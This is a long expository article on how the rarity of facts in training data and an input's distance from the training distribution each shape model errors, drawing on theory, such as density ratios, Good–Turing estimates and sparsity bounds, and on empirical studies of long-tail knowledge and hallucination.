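# Rarity in training data and distance from the training distribution: how each affects what a model gets wrong

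## What it means for an input to be rare, and what it means for it to be far

Many of a machine-learning model's mistakes come from gaps in its training data. An input is rare, or obscure, if few training examples bear on it, as when a language model's training text mentions a village councillor once and a president a million times. An input is far if no training example resembles it closely, even if everything it mentions is familiar. Rarity and distance are different properties, although researchers often treat them as one problem and rare inputs do tend to be far in ordinary data.

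Rarity and distance are both relative to the training distribution, the process or population that the examples come from. For a language model, this is roughly people writing things that end up on the web. Developers collect a finite training sample from it. The support of the distribution is the set of inputs with a probability above zero, and it is much larger than any sample. For example, tomorrow's report of a local football match is in no corpus today, but the people who wrote last week's report could easily write it, so it is unseen but in-distribution. A model generalises when it does well on inputs outside its training sample.

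The standard theory of generalisation assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, which the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a "contract". *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) writes P_tr(X, Y) for the training distribution over inputs X and correct outputs Y, and P_te(X, Y) for the test distribution, and classes any problem where P_tr ≠ P_te as out-of-distribution. The survey's examples include a model that learned from photographs and must now recognise paintings, and a model that must now deal mostly with demographic groups that made up a minority of its training data. The paintings look unlike the photographs, whereas the minority groups were already in the training data and only their proportion has changed.

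"Out-of-distribution" therefore means little until someone states what differs. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) give a practical reason to do so in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They measured two families of language models, OLMo2 and OPT, on several out-of-distribution test sets throughout fine-tuning. After controlling for performance on the original task, they found that results on any two test sets could be positively or negatively correlated, depending on the model.

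By Zipf's law, the n-th most common item in a body of text has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n, so a few items are very common and most are rare. The rare items form the long tail. Each occurs seldom, but together they make up a large share of the data. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2, a language model with public training data. China has 441 million mentions and Luxembourg 6.8 million, about 65 times fewer. Luxembourg is still well known, and the tail continues down to people and places with a single exposure, meaning one occurrence in the data.

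### The unit of the count

How rare an input is depends on what is counted. *RPDR* (2026), a work on answering obscure questions, defines a question q as long-tail if f(e_q) ≤ τ, where e_q is the entity the question is about, f is the entity's frequency and τ is a threshold. This definition ignores wording, so a plain question and a bizarre one about the same person are classified the same way.

Even "the same person" can be counted in more than one way, because people have several names. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, give the example of the footballer Pelé, whose full name, Edson Arantes do Nascimento, is far less familiar. In a preliminary test, they gave Pythia-12B pairs of questions that differed only in the name of the subject, and the model got one right and the other wrong in 23.7% of pairs. They then built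 a larger test from Wikipedia's redirect pages and ran 13 models on it. Small spelling changes did little harm, while aliases and abbreviations did more. Accuracy correlated with both the frequency of the particular name and the total frequency of the person under all names, and the total often explained differences in accuracy that the name's own frequency did not. Both counts are therefore valid measures of exposure, one to the name and the other to the person.

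The unit can also be a concept, a word, a grammatical construction or a whole task. The whole input is not a useful unit, because almost no question longer than a few words has an exact copy in the training data, and "rare" would then only mean that the input had not appeared before.

Distance, by contrast, is how much the whole input differs from the training examples, usually the nearest ones, under a stated measure of similarity. The input's subject, phrasing, language, format and order of parts all contribute to it. The distance also depends on which measure is used.

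### Four questions about birthplaces

| | Near: the usual form | Far: the form reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Common subject | In what city was J. M. Coetzee born? | Which winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature was born in Cape Town? |
| Rare subject | In what town was a certain former deputy mayor born? (with the name given) | Which former deputy mayor was born in that town? (with the town given) |

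The upper left cell is the easy one. The lower left cell holds questions that have an ordinary form but whose answers hardly appear in the training data. Birthdays are a pure case because they can't be inferred from anything else about a person. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a model with no further training should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

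Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, call a question direct if its answer is the entity that comes later in the source text, and reverse if its answer is the entity that comes first. Their example is the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may link the band to the club and still fail when the question starts from the club. Whether the reverse question is "far" depends on the measure. A direct question and its reverse share most of their content, so they would be far apart only under a measure that takes into account which entity is given and which is asked for.

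The upper right cell contains inputs that are common but far. An input can be both because we count how often its parts occur in the training data, but measure distance for the input as a whole. Coetzee and Cape Town are both common, but the question combines them in an unusual way. If inputs had no parts that could recombine, this cell would be empty. The ability to handle new combinations of parts that each occurred in training is called compositional generalisation.

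Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, found inputs of this sort in real data. CLIP is a type of model that matches images with captions. From two standard collections of captioned photographs they kept the samples whose objects never all appeared together in the model's training data, although each object had appeared at least once. When the task was to find the image for a caption, 17 to 44% of the samples qualified, depending on the training set. CLIP did about as well on these as on combinations it had met. What predicted success was the frequency of the separate objects, which the authors combined as a geometric mean:

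f_avg = (f(o₁) × f(o₂) × … × f(oₙ))^(1/n)

If one object was seen a million times and another a hundred times, their geometric mean is 10,000, so a single rare object can greatly lower the mean for the whole sample. In this experiment, the rarity of the objects mattered a good deal, while the novelty of their combination mattered fairly little. But the combinations were only mildly novel, because a picture of four objects counted as new if all four had never appeared together, even if any two or three of them often had.

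A model does not necessarily fail on inputs that are both rare and far from the training distribution. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) analyses a linear model whose input features follow a long-tailed frequency distribution. The test inputs combine t features that each appeared exactly once in training and never together. Under the paper's conditions, the expected squared error on these inputs is at most σ²t, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the training labels. Each rare feature adds error, but combining them in a new way adds none, because a linear model computes its output by summing the features' contributions.

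Neural networks have no such guarantee. Zhou and colleagues tested networks on adding three handwritten digits. A network that processed each digit separately could handle combinations that were absent from its training data, while a network of the same family that processed all three images at once did much worse. The test inputs were equally novel for both, so the effect of novelty depended on the architecture.

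### Why rare things tend to be far

A simple geometric argument links rarity and distance. Suppose the data vary along d dimensions and D training examples are scattered evenly over the whole range. The distance from a new input to its nearest training example then shrinks in proportion to D^(−1/d), a result that Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) use in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. Halving the distance therefore takes 2^d times as many examples.

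The same reasoning applies to the examples of a single thing if they are also spread evenly over their own region. Suppose two things vary equally, but one has a thousandth as many training examples as the other. A new instance of the rarer thing is typically about 32 times as far from its nearest example in two dimensions, but only about twice as far in ten. So having fewer examples makes the nearest one more distant, but when the data vary in many ways, even a very large difference in count may change that distance only modestly.

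Text offers a simple example of how rarity and distance are linked. Thousands of pages, including biographies, quizzes and lists of people from Cape Town, mention a famous novelist's birthplace. Together they cover most ways of asking about it, including the reverse question of who was born there. A deputy mayor's birthplace may appear in only one sentence on a council website, so any question that differs from that sentence is some distance from everything the model has read about the deputy mayor.

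This makes rarity and distance confounds of each other, meaning that each varies with the other and could explain an effect attributed to it. For example, a novel metaphor uses a word in an unfamiliar way, so its novelty seems to be a matter of distance. One might try to detect it by surprisal, which is high when a language model gives the word a low probability in its context. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) compares surprisal with the word's rarity in the training data of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Rarity correlates with novelty scores at about 0.63. Surprisal reaches 0.62 early in training and then declines to about 0.46, so although it takes context into account, it never correlates with novelty more strongly than a simple word count does.

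Rarity is also correlated with properties other than distance. Chan and colleagues found that frequently mentioned countries tend to be larger, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. Early in training, their small models answered questions about which of two countries is larger by picking the one with more mentions. This method is right fairly often, but it wrongly picks France over Brazil, which is about fifteen times as large.

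### "Long-tail" and "out-of-distribution" in current use

Current terminology barely distinguishes rarity from distance. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rare knowledge, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) concede that the term "long-tail knowledge" has "no single agreed-upon definition". They deliberately use it broadly, to cover rare entities, dialects, little-documented languages, rare diseases, the mixing of two languages in a sentence, and events after the end of a model's training data.

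Some of these cases are rare in the plain sense. An event after the cutoff is different because it may be world-famous within a day and still have a count of zero, since the developers collected the data before it happened. The survey attributes failures on mixed languages to "compositional rarity rather than absence of component knowledge", which fairly describes the common-but-far cell. It calls low frequency a necessary but insufficient condition for long-tail knowledge, yet still places all these cases on an axis of frequency.

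The term "out-of-distribution" is used even more loosely. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images, using ordinary photographs of everyday scenes and street traffic with common categories of object. Two older image-and-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, scored how well the name of each object fitted its picture. A pair of picture and name became a candidate for the out-of-distribution set if its score was too low or if a wrong name scored higher. The hard part of the set consists of pairs that both models flagged. Most of the newer models did roughly 20 to 30% worse on the hard part than on in-distribution pairs, which neither CLIP nor BLIP-2 had flagged.

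That result shows that pictures that are difficult for two models tend to be difficult for others. It does not show that the pictures are far from the training data, since a small object half hidden at the edge of a street scene is difficult whatever the training data contain. Lin and colleagues do report negligible overlap between such pairs and the training data of open models. For closed models, whose data they could not inspect, they infer from the fall in accuracy that the pictures are out-of-distribution, so that fall cannot also be evidence that distance causes errors. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) treat programming languages as out-of-distribution largely because few public code repositories use them, which is a measure of rarity.

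### Changing one and keeping the other

Researchers need to establish whether rarity and distance each affect a model's errors when the other is held fixed. They can ask the same form of question about subjects that appear in the training data with very different frequency, or ask about the same subject in familiar and unfamiliar forms. Those with access to the training process have a stronger option called similarity pruning, in which they remove the training examples most similar to the test items and train the model again.

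Rarity and distance can be hard to separate in practice. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests models on the same grammatical patterns with common words and then with very rare ones. On one passive pattern the average score drops from 80.4 to 65.8, while on a pattern with causative verbs it barely changes, from 73.8 to 74.1. The passive drop can't be attributed to rarity alone, because a rare verb has also seldom appeared in the passive, so the new sentence is farther from the training examples as well as rarer. *FreqBLiMP* treats such drops as an interaction between the rarity of a word and the familiarity of its surroundings.

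The answer matters because the remedies differ. If too few examples mention the deputy mayor, developers can add text about deputy mayors or use retrieval, where the system looks up a document and gives it to the model along with the question. Neither would obviously fix the problem if the model already has Coetzee's birthplace in its parameters and fails only on the reversed question. Calderon and colleagues distinguish encoding, whether a fact is stored in the model at all, from recall, whether a given question brings it out. For encoding failures, they recommend changes such as more data or a larger model in pretraining, the first training on a large general corpus. For recall failures, they suggest post-training, the later training that shapes how a model answers and acts, and letting the model reason before it answers. If the unfamiliar part is a procedure, such as a long calculation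 in an unusual format, a tool that carries it out may help more than any number of further examples.

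## Whether mathematics can separate the two

The simplest formal way to tell a rare input from one outside the support is to compare its probability in training and in testing. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x under the training distribution and q(x) its probability under the test distribution. For continuous inputs such as images, p and q are densities, meaning probability per unit of volume. The density ratio is

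w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

An input that is equally common in both distributions has w = 1, and one that is rare in training but common in the test has a large w. If p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is, and the correct answers stay the same, the ratio converts error on one distribution into error on the other:

test error = Σ q(x) × error(x) = Σ p(x) × w(x) × error(x)

Here error(x) is how often the model gets x wrong. The test error is therefore an average over the training distribution, with the error on each input multiplied by w(x).

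Suppose that a demographic group makes up 1% of the training distribution and 50% of the test distribution, with the same mix of people inside it in both. The ratio of test frequency to training frequency, w, is then 50 for its members and about 0.5 for everybody else. A model with a 1% error on fresh draws from the training distribution could make all its mistakes within the group and so get every member wrong. Its test error would then be 50 × 1% = 50%. If its mistakes were spread evenly over everyone, its test error would stay at 1%. Rarity therefore limits the test error but doesn't determine it, because the test error can be anything up to the training-distribution error times the largest w.

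No such limit exists if the test includes inputs with p(x) = 0. A model can be right about everything the training source could produce and wrong about every other input. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with training photographs of cats and dogs that all happen to have a red pixel in the top left corner. A classifier that swaps the two animals whenever that pixel is yellow fits these photographs perfectly. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, point out that assuming the relation between inputs and labels is the same everywhere tells us little about inputs the source could not produce.

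Aaronson and colleagues also work out how many extra examples rarity calls for. They use the weight ratio ρ(ε), which is the lowest value of training probability divided by test probability over all sets of inputs with a test probability of at least ε. Suppose that some rule in a given class labels every input correctly. Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of training examples that suffices is then proportional to

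VCdim / (ε × ρ(ε))

With that many examples, there is a high probability that every rule in the class that fits them all has a test error of at most ε. VCdim, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. In the example of the 1% group, ρ is 1/50, so roughly fifty times as many examples are enough as when the two distributions are the same. As ρ approaches 0, this number grows without limit, and at 0 the theorem gives no guarantee.

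The boundary of the training distribution's support is exact in theory, but nobody can locate it from a finite sample. A kind of input with a probability of one in ten million lies inside the support, yet a million independent draws will miss it about 90% of the time. Very little text would fall outside the boundary anyway, since almost any string of words has some chance of ending up on the web.

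### Unseen inputs from the same source

The Good–Turing formula, developed by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, estimates the chance that the next draw from a source will be an item not yet in the sample. The estimate is N₁/N, where N is the number of draws so far and N₁ is the number of items that have occurred exactly once. If a sample of news text contains 10,000 mentions of people, and 2,000 people are mentioned only once, the chance that the next mention is of someone new is about 20%.

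We can see why by taking out one of the 10,000 mentions at random and treating it as the next draw. The person it names is absent from the other 9,999 only if that person was mentioned just once, which is true for 2,000 of the 10,000 mentions.

About a fifth of future mentions will therefore be of people who are not in the sample. These people are unseen but in-distribution, because the source is the same and w = 1 for all of them. Testing a model only on new people changes the distribution, but it raises their w only to 1/0.2 = 5, so the error on them is at most five times the error on ordinary fresh draws. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the same reasoning for its claim about birthdays that occur once in the training data.

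The estimate assumes independent draws from an unchanging source, so it can't account for a war or an election that makes unknown people famous. When the items are whole sentences, the estimated chance that the next one is new is close to 100%, so a new sentence isn't evidence that the distribution has changed.

### Splitting a drop in performance

Real test sets often differ from the training data in several ways at once, and researchers have proposed formal methods of separating them. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish two kinds of shift in collections of images. They consider features z, such as colour or background, that do not determine the correct label y. Diversity shift concerns values of z that occur in only one of the two distributions. Correlation shift concerns values that occur in both but go with different labels:

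D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

S is the set of values for which p(z) or q(z) is zero, and T is the set for which both are nonzero. Both measures range from 0 to 1. Ye and colleagues estimate them by training a network to classify pictures as coming from the training or the test set, and then estimating the densities of the features it extracts.

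| Image collection | What changes between training and test | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Which colour goes with which handwritten digits | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| NICO | Which backgrounds go with animals and which with vehicles | 0.11 | 0.24 |
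| ImageNet-V2 | Almost nothing visible, compared with the original ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The distinction matters for training because none of the 15 out-of-distribution methods that Ye and colleagues tested did consistently better than ordinary training on both kinds of shift. The distinction is still in use. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), for example, describes diversity shift as test data from a region of the input space unseen in training.

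But diversity shift doesn't measure distance. A cartoon just outside the range of the training pictures adds as much to it as one that is nothing like them. In practice it doesn't identify the boundary of the support either, because the estimation procedure treats any density below 10^(−12) as zero, so it counts extremely rare features as absent. The estimates can also be very noisy. For a collection of tissue slides from different hospitals, the estimated diversity shift is 1.07 ± 0.80, although the true value can't exceed 1.

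Correlation shift can be the rarity of a combination in the training data. In NICO, an animal on snow appears in 30 of the 3,280 training pictures and 90 of the 400 test pictures, a density ratio of about 25. Animals and snow are both common in the training data, but mostly in separate pictures. Four such combinations make up less than 4% of the training pictures and 90% of the test pictures.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the drop in a model's performance instead of the shift in the data. They call the training distribution P and the test distribution Q, and define a shared distribution S that gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. Its density is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). R_P(x) is the model's average loss on x if the correct outputs follow the training distribution, and R_Q(x) is the same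 for the test distribution. E_S stands for an average over inputs from S, and likewise for P and Q. The drop then has three parts:

| Part of the drop | Formula | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harder but familiar inputs | E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | Give such examples more weight in training |
| Changed input-output relation | E_S[R_Q − R_P] | Add missing features, or label new data |
| Infrequent or unseen inputs | E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | Collect such inputs and train again |

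When the parts are added, the averages over S cancel, leaving the total drop. S is a theoretical construct that nobody can sample from, so Cai and colleagues approximate it by reweighting the real data. They train a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and give the most weight to examples that look like they came from the other set.

One test of the method used a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. When the training data contained only people aged 25 or under and the test covered the general population, the method attributed most of the drop in accuracy to infrequent or unseen inputs. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In a second version, the training data included older people but over-represented young ones. The method then attributed a larger part of the drop to familiar but harder inputs, and reweighting the existing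 examples raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. New data was needed only when older people were absent from the training data, not when they were rare.

In a third test, the relation between the model's inputs and the outcome changed. Cai and colleagues trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, deliberately leaving out education. The model was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Two people with identical inputs therefore had different chances of having a job, depending on their state. Including education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

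Neither rarity nor distance explains the drop in performance in Maryland, so evaluators have to rule out a change in the relation between inputs and labels before they attribute a drop to either. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that such changes are the main cause of lost performance in a wide range of real cases.

As the name of its last part suggests, the method of Cai and colleagues does not separate rare inputs from absent ones. In the shared distribution, a test input's weight is proportional to p/(p + q), which equals 1/(1 + w). This is 0.5 for an input with w = 1, about 0.02 for one with w = 50, and 0 outside the support. The method therefore treats a group fifty times rarer in training than in the test almost the same as one missing from training. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between harder inputs and infrequent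 ones can be somewhat arbitrary.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the effect of each change over every order in which the changes could be made. It also notes that many shifts don't affect a given model and some improve its performance, so a measured difference between two distributions doesn't by itself explain errors.

### Guarantees beyond the support

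Yu and colleagues stress that a model can generalise to a different distribution only under assumptions about how the two distributions differ. Aaronson and colleagues, for example, assume that the correct label depends on only a few features of the input.

Suppose that an input has n features and that the label depends on at most k of them. A rule of this kind is k-sparse. The main theorem requires a number of training examples proportional to

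(VCdim + k log n) / ε

again up to a logarithmic factor, where VCdim now refers to rules that use k features. The k log n is the cost of not knowing in advance which features matter. With high probability, every k-sparse rule that fits all the examples then has a test error of at most ε. This holds for every test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by the true rule or the learned one. All the other features can change in any way, even if no complete test input could have occurred in training.

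The theorem gives one answer to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green until a certain date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits both the rule "emeralds are green" and the rule "emeralds are grue". Under the "green" rule, colour depends only on the kind of stone, but under the "grue" rule it also depends on the date. A limit of one feature per rule therefore excludes the "grue" rule and allows the "green" one.

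Aaronson and colleagues extend the result in several directions:

- If the distributions match only approximately on the relevant features, with a weight ratio of at least r, the required number of examples grows by a factor of about 1/r.
- If single features mean little by themselves, as with the inputs to many neural networks, a similar theorem covers rules that depend on a few directions in the input space.
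- If no rule fits the data perfectly, the test error is at most (opt + λ)/r + ε. Here opt is the lowest training error that any rule in the class can reach, and λ is the lowest sum of training and test error for a single rule.

The condition on the learned rule is essential, as the classifier that swaps cats and dogs at a yellow pixel shows. If "cat or dog" counts as a single feature, this classifier uses two features, so it is still a candidate when k = 2. It fits the training photographs but fails on the new ones, and the theorem does not guarantee its accuracy there because the distribution of the pixel has changed. Applying the theorem to a large neural network would require knowing which features the network uses, and researchers can rarely list them.

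The theorem therefore applies the support limit to an input's relevant features rather than to the whole input. An input can be far from every training example and still be safe if its relevant features are familiar. If those features take values that never occur in training, the original problem remains.

Aaronson and colleagues also ran a small experiment with census data, training models on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and testing them on Texans. They varied how many of the 711 data columns each model used. Accuracy in Texas, averaged over the two income classes, peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 700. Accuracy on held-out Californians hardly changed, at 87.5% and 87.6%. The models that used more columns relied on ones whose distributions differed more between the two states. This fits the theory but does not verify its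 condition, because the condition concerns the joint distribution of the relevant features and they compared columns one at a time.

Smoothness is another assumption that can replace overlap. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that stable extrapolation beyond the sampled region is possible for certain smooth functions of very many variables. With one variable, the error shrinks much more slowly with extra data outside the sampled region than inside it. With infinitely many variables, the error already shrinks slowly inside the region, and extrapolation may make it shrink only a little more slowly.

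### Objections from density and distance

A point can have a high probability density and still be far from every training example. Consider a standard Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions. Its density is highest at the centre. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so a typical sample lies about √1000 ≈ 31.6 units away. The density at the centre is around 10^217 times the density at a typical sample, but practically no samples fall near the centre. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) discusses this mismatch, which had led other researchers to judge inputs by whether their density is typical instead of high.

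The example shows that density at a single point is a poor measure of rarity. The probability of a region is a better one. The region within 20 units of the centre has a probability of almost zero because its volume is so small compared with the space farther out. By this measure the centre is extremely rare, but it is not especially far from the data. A typical sample lies about 31.6 units from the centre and about √2000 ≈ 44.7 units from another typical sample. Rarity and distance can therefore both be calculated for the Gaussian, and a region can be extremely rare without being especially far from the data.

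Le Lan and Dinh's main objection is that density depends on the choice of coordinates. If an invertible function f gives each input x a new description f(x), the density changes to

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

in one dimension, and a similar formula holds in more. Where f stretches the space the density falls, and where f compresses it the density rises. Under weak conditions, some choice of f makes the density the same everywhere, so that no input looks rarer than any other. Even a perfect estimate of the density would therefore not show which inputs are anomalous, and this may be part of the reason why trained image models often fail to flag foreign pictures by their likelihood.

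The density ratio avoids this problem because a change of coordinates divides p and q by the same factor, which cancels in q/p. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, demonstrated this for methods that physicists use to search for unusual particle collisions. In a toy problem, the background and signal data followed Gaussians with means of 0 and 1. Two methods based on density worked reasonably well in the original coordinates but failed after a change of coordinates that made the background uniform. A classifier that estimated the ratio between a mixed sample and a background sample did equally well in all the coordinate systems. The probability of a region does not depend on coordinates either. But a ratio needs two distributions, so an evaluator who has one strange input and no test distribution can't use it to judge whether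 that input is unusual.

Distance to the nearest training example also depends on how one describes the input. Suppose the input is a man who is 1.80 m tall and weighs 80 kg, and the training data contains a man of the same height who weighs 75 kg and a man of the same weight who is 1.50 m tall. In metres and kilograms, their distances from the input are 5 and 0.3, so the shorter man is nearer. In centimetres and kilograms, the distances are 5 and 30, so the lighter man is nearer.

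Learned representations raise the same difficulty. Cai and colleagues analysed two networks that classified land use in satellite images and did worse on images from later years. One had ordinary training, and the other was trained to produce similar features for earlier and later images. The analysis attributed most of the ordinary network's drop in performance to inputs that differed from the training data, and most of the other network's drop to a changed relation between features and labels. How new the same images appeared therefore depended on the features.

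With a fixed representation, however, distance does have a precise role. Suppose that a model predicts a number by averaging the outputs of the k training examples nearest to an input, all of them within distance d. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in those outputs, and suppose that the correct output changes by at most L per unit of distance. The expected squared error of the prediction is then at most

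σ²/k + L²d²

More examples at the same distance reduce σ²/k but leave L²d² unchanged, and the same number of closer examples does the opposite. Count and distance therefore contribute separately to the bound, even though collecting more data usually improves both. A representation is useful if L is small, so that inputs close together have similar answers. Researchers should choose the representation before they look at a model's errors, because afterward they could probably find one that places the failed inputs far from the training data.

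### Whether every test input is an extrapolation

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue more broadly, in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, that models almost always extrapolate when the data have many dimensions. They define a model as interpolating if a new input lies within the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them all, and as extrapolating otherwise. For examples spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions, a new input is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of examples exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d, which is roughly 11 trillion in 100 dimensions. Having data that lie on a simple curve doesn't help if the curve winds through many dimensions.

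Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took features from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and picked some of the features' 512 dimensions at random. With 10 dimensions, 90% or more of the test images in three standard collections lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the shares were 14%, 0% and 1%. If almost every test input is an extrapolation, distinguishing near inputs from far ones may seem pointless.

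The argument is correct about convex hulls, but the hull of a finite sample is not the same as the support of the distribution it came from. New draws from a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian almost always fall outside the hull of a million earlier ones, although they come from the same distribution and have w = 1. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that in high dimensions even ordinary generalisation requires extrapolation in this sense. Conversely, a pixel-by-pixel blend of two training photographs lies inside the hull by definition, but hardly any real photograph resembles the resulting double image.

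Balestriero and colleagues similarly argue that, since current models perform well while extrapolating, whether inputs lie inside or outside the hull does not indicate how well a model will generalise. How far outside an input lies may still matter. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also places all its test images outside the hull of the training images, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited".

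## Obscure facts asked in familiar and unfamiliar ways

Some of the earliest detailed evidence on rare facts comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, in which Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in two standard trivia collections. They used entity linking, in which software recognises the names of people, places and things in a text and matches them to database entries. For a question about the poet Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

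A document that mentions both names may still not contain the answer. Kandpal and colleagues checked one document by hand for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting the documents that mention just one of the names predicted accuracy less well. For example, thousands of pages about Florence don't help with a question about a little-known poet born there. Among questions whose two names appear together in fewer than five documents, the count for a single name no longer correlated with accuracy.

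When documents were counted by pair, accuracy rose steeply with the count. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly with around 10 relevant documents and over 55% with around 10,000. The questions all had the same format, so this is fairly close to a test of rarity with the form held constant.

Kandpal and colleagues also looked at human accuracy to check whether rare questions are harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. The rare questions were therefore not harder to understand, although this doesn't show how hard their answers are to remember.

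They then tested whether the link was causal. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and chose 100 questions from each range of document counts. They deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that had few, since both models did badly on them.

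The experiment shows that the documents mattered, but it changed both rarity and distance. Deleting every document about Dante and Florence reduces their number to zero and removes the texts most similar to the question. To separate the two effects, researchers could delete nine tenths of the documents while preserving the variety of their wording, or keep the number of documents the same and reduce that variety.

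Kandpal and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. Extending that line suggested that a model would need over 10^18 parameters to match humans, several million times as many as BLOOM-176B. More data looked unpromising too, because facts that are rare in one collection of text tend to be rare in others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the collections' document counts. Recent models recall many obscure facts though they are far smaller than the line suggested was necessary, so it was a poor guide to models trained later and in other ways.

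Retrieval helped more. When Kandpal and colleagues gave the open GPT-Neo models the paragraph containing the answer, accuracy was higher on questions about rare facts than on those about common ones, as it was for humans. Three paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search also improved accuracy, however many relevant documents were in the training data, but especially for rare facts. The search was slightly less likely to find the right text for those facts.

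### Why rarity alone forces errors

A model can get a rare fact wrong even when the question is ordinary. The explanation involves both items that occur once in the training data and items that never occur in it.

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) examines cases that appear only once in the training data. A learner memorises an example's label if it gives that label after training on the example but probably would not have done so otherwise. Suppose 10,000 training photographs of birds include 1,000 species with one photograph each. A cautious learner might ignore these photographs, since any of them could be mislabelled. But if each of these species makes up about one in 10,000 future photographs, together they make up about 10%, and the cautious learner will get most of those wrong.

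The survey *SoK* (2023) explains that a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful example of a rare group, so the learner can't memorise only the correct labels. To reach near-optimal accuracy, it must memorise single examples, including some mislabelled ones. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites supporting experiments on images and text, but says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

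A model cannot memorise a fact that never occurred in its training data. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied arbitrary facts, which cannot be inferred from any pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assumed ideal conditions, in which documents are drawn independently from an unchanging source and each contains at most one such fact, which is always true. They also assumed that the model is calibrated, meaning here that the statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often in the source.

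Suppose that 20% of the facts in the training data occur exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of the next facts from the source will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements that are absent from its training data. It has no way to tell which of these are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all the new statements it generates will be false. With a probability of at least 99% over training sets, the bound is

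rate of false statements ≥ m − c − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

Here m is the share of training facts that occur once, c is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of true facts, H is the number of plausible falsehoods and n is the number of training documents. The bound also requires that no unseen fact is much more probable than the average unseen fact.

For lunches, F/H is tiny because there are so many ways to be wrong. For birthdays it is 1/364, so the third term is about 0.82 and the bound guarantees nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* solves this problem and extends the result to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know":

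error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

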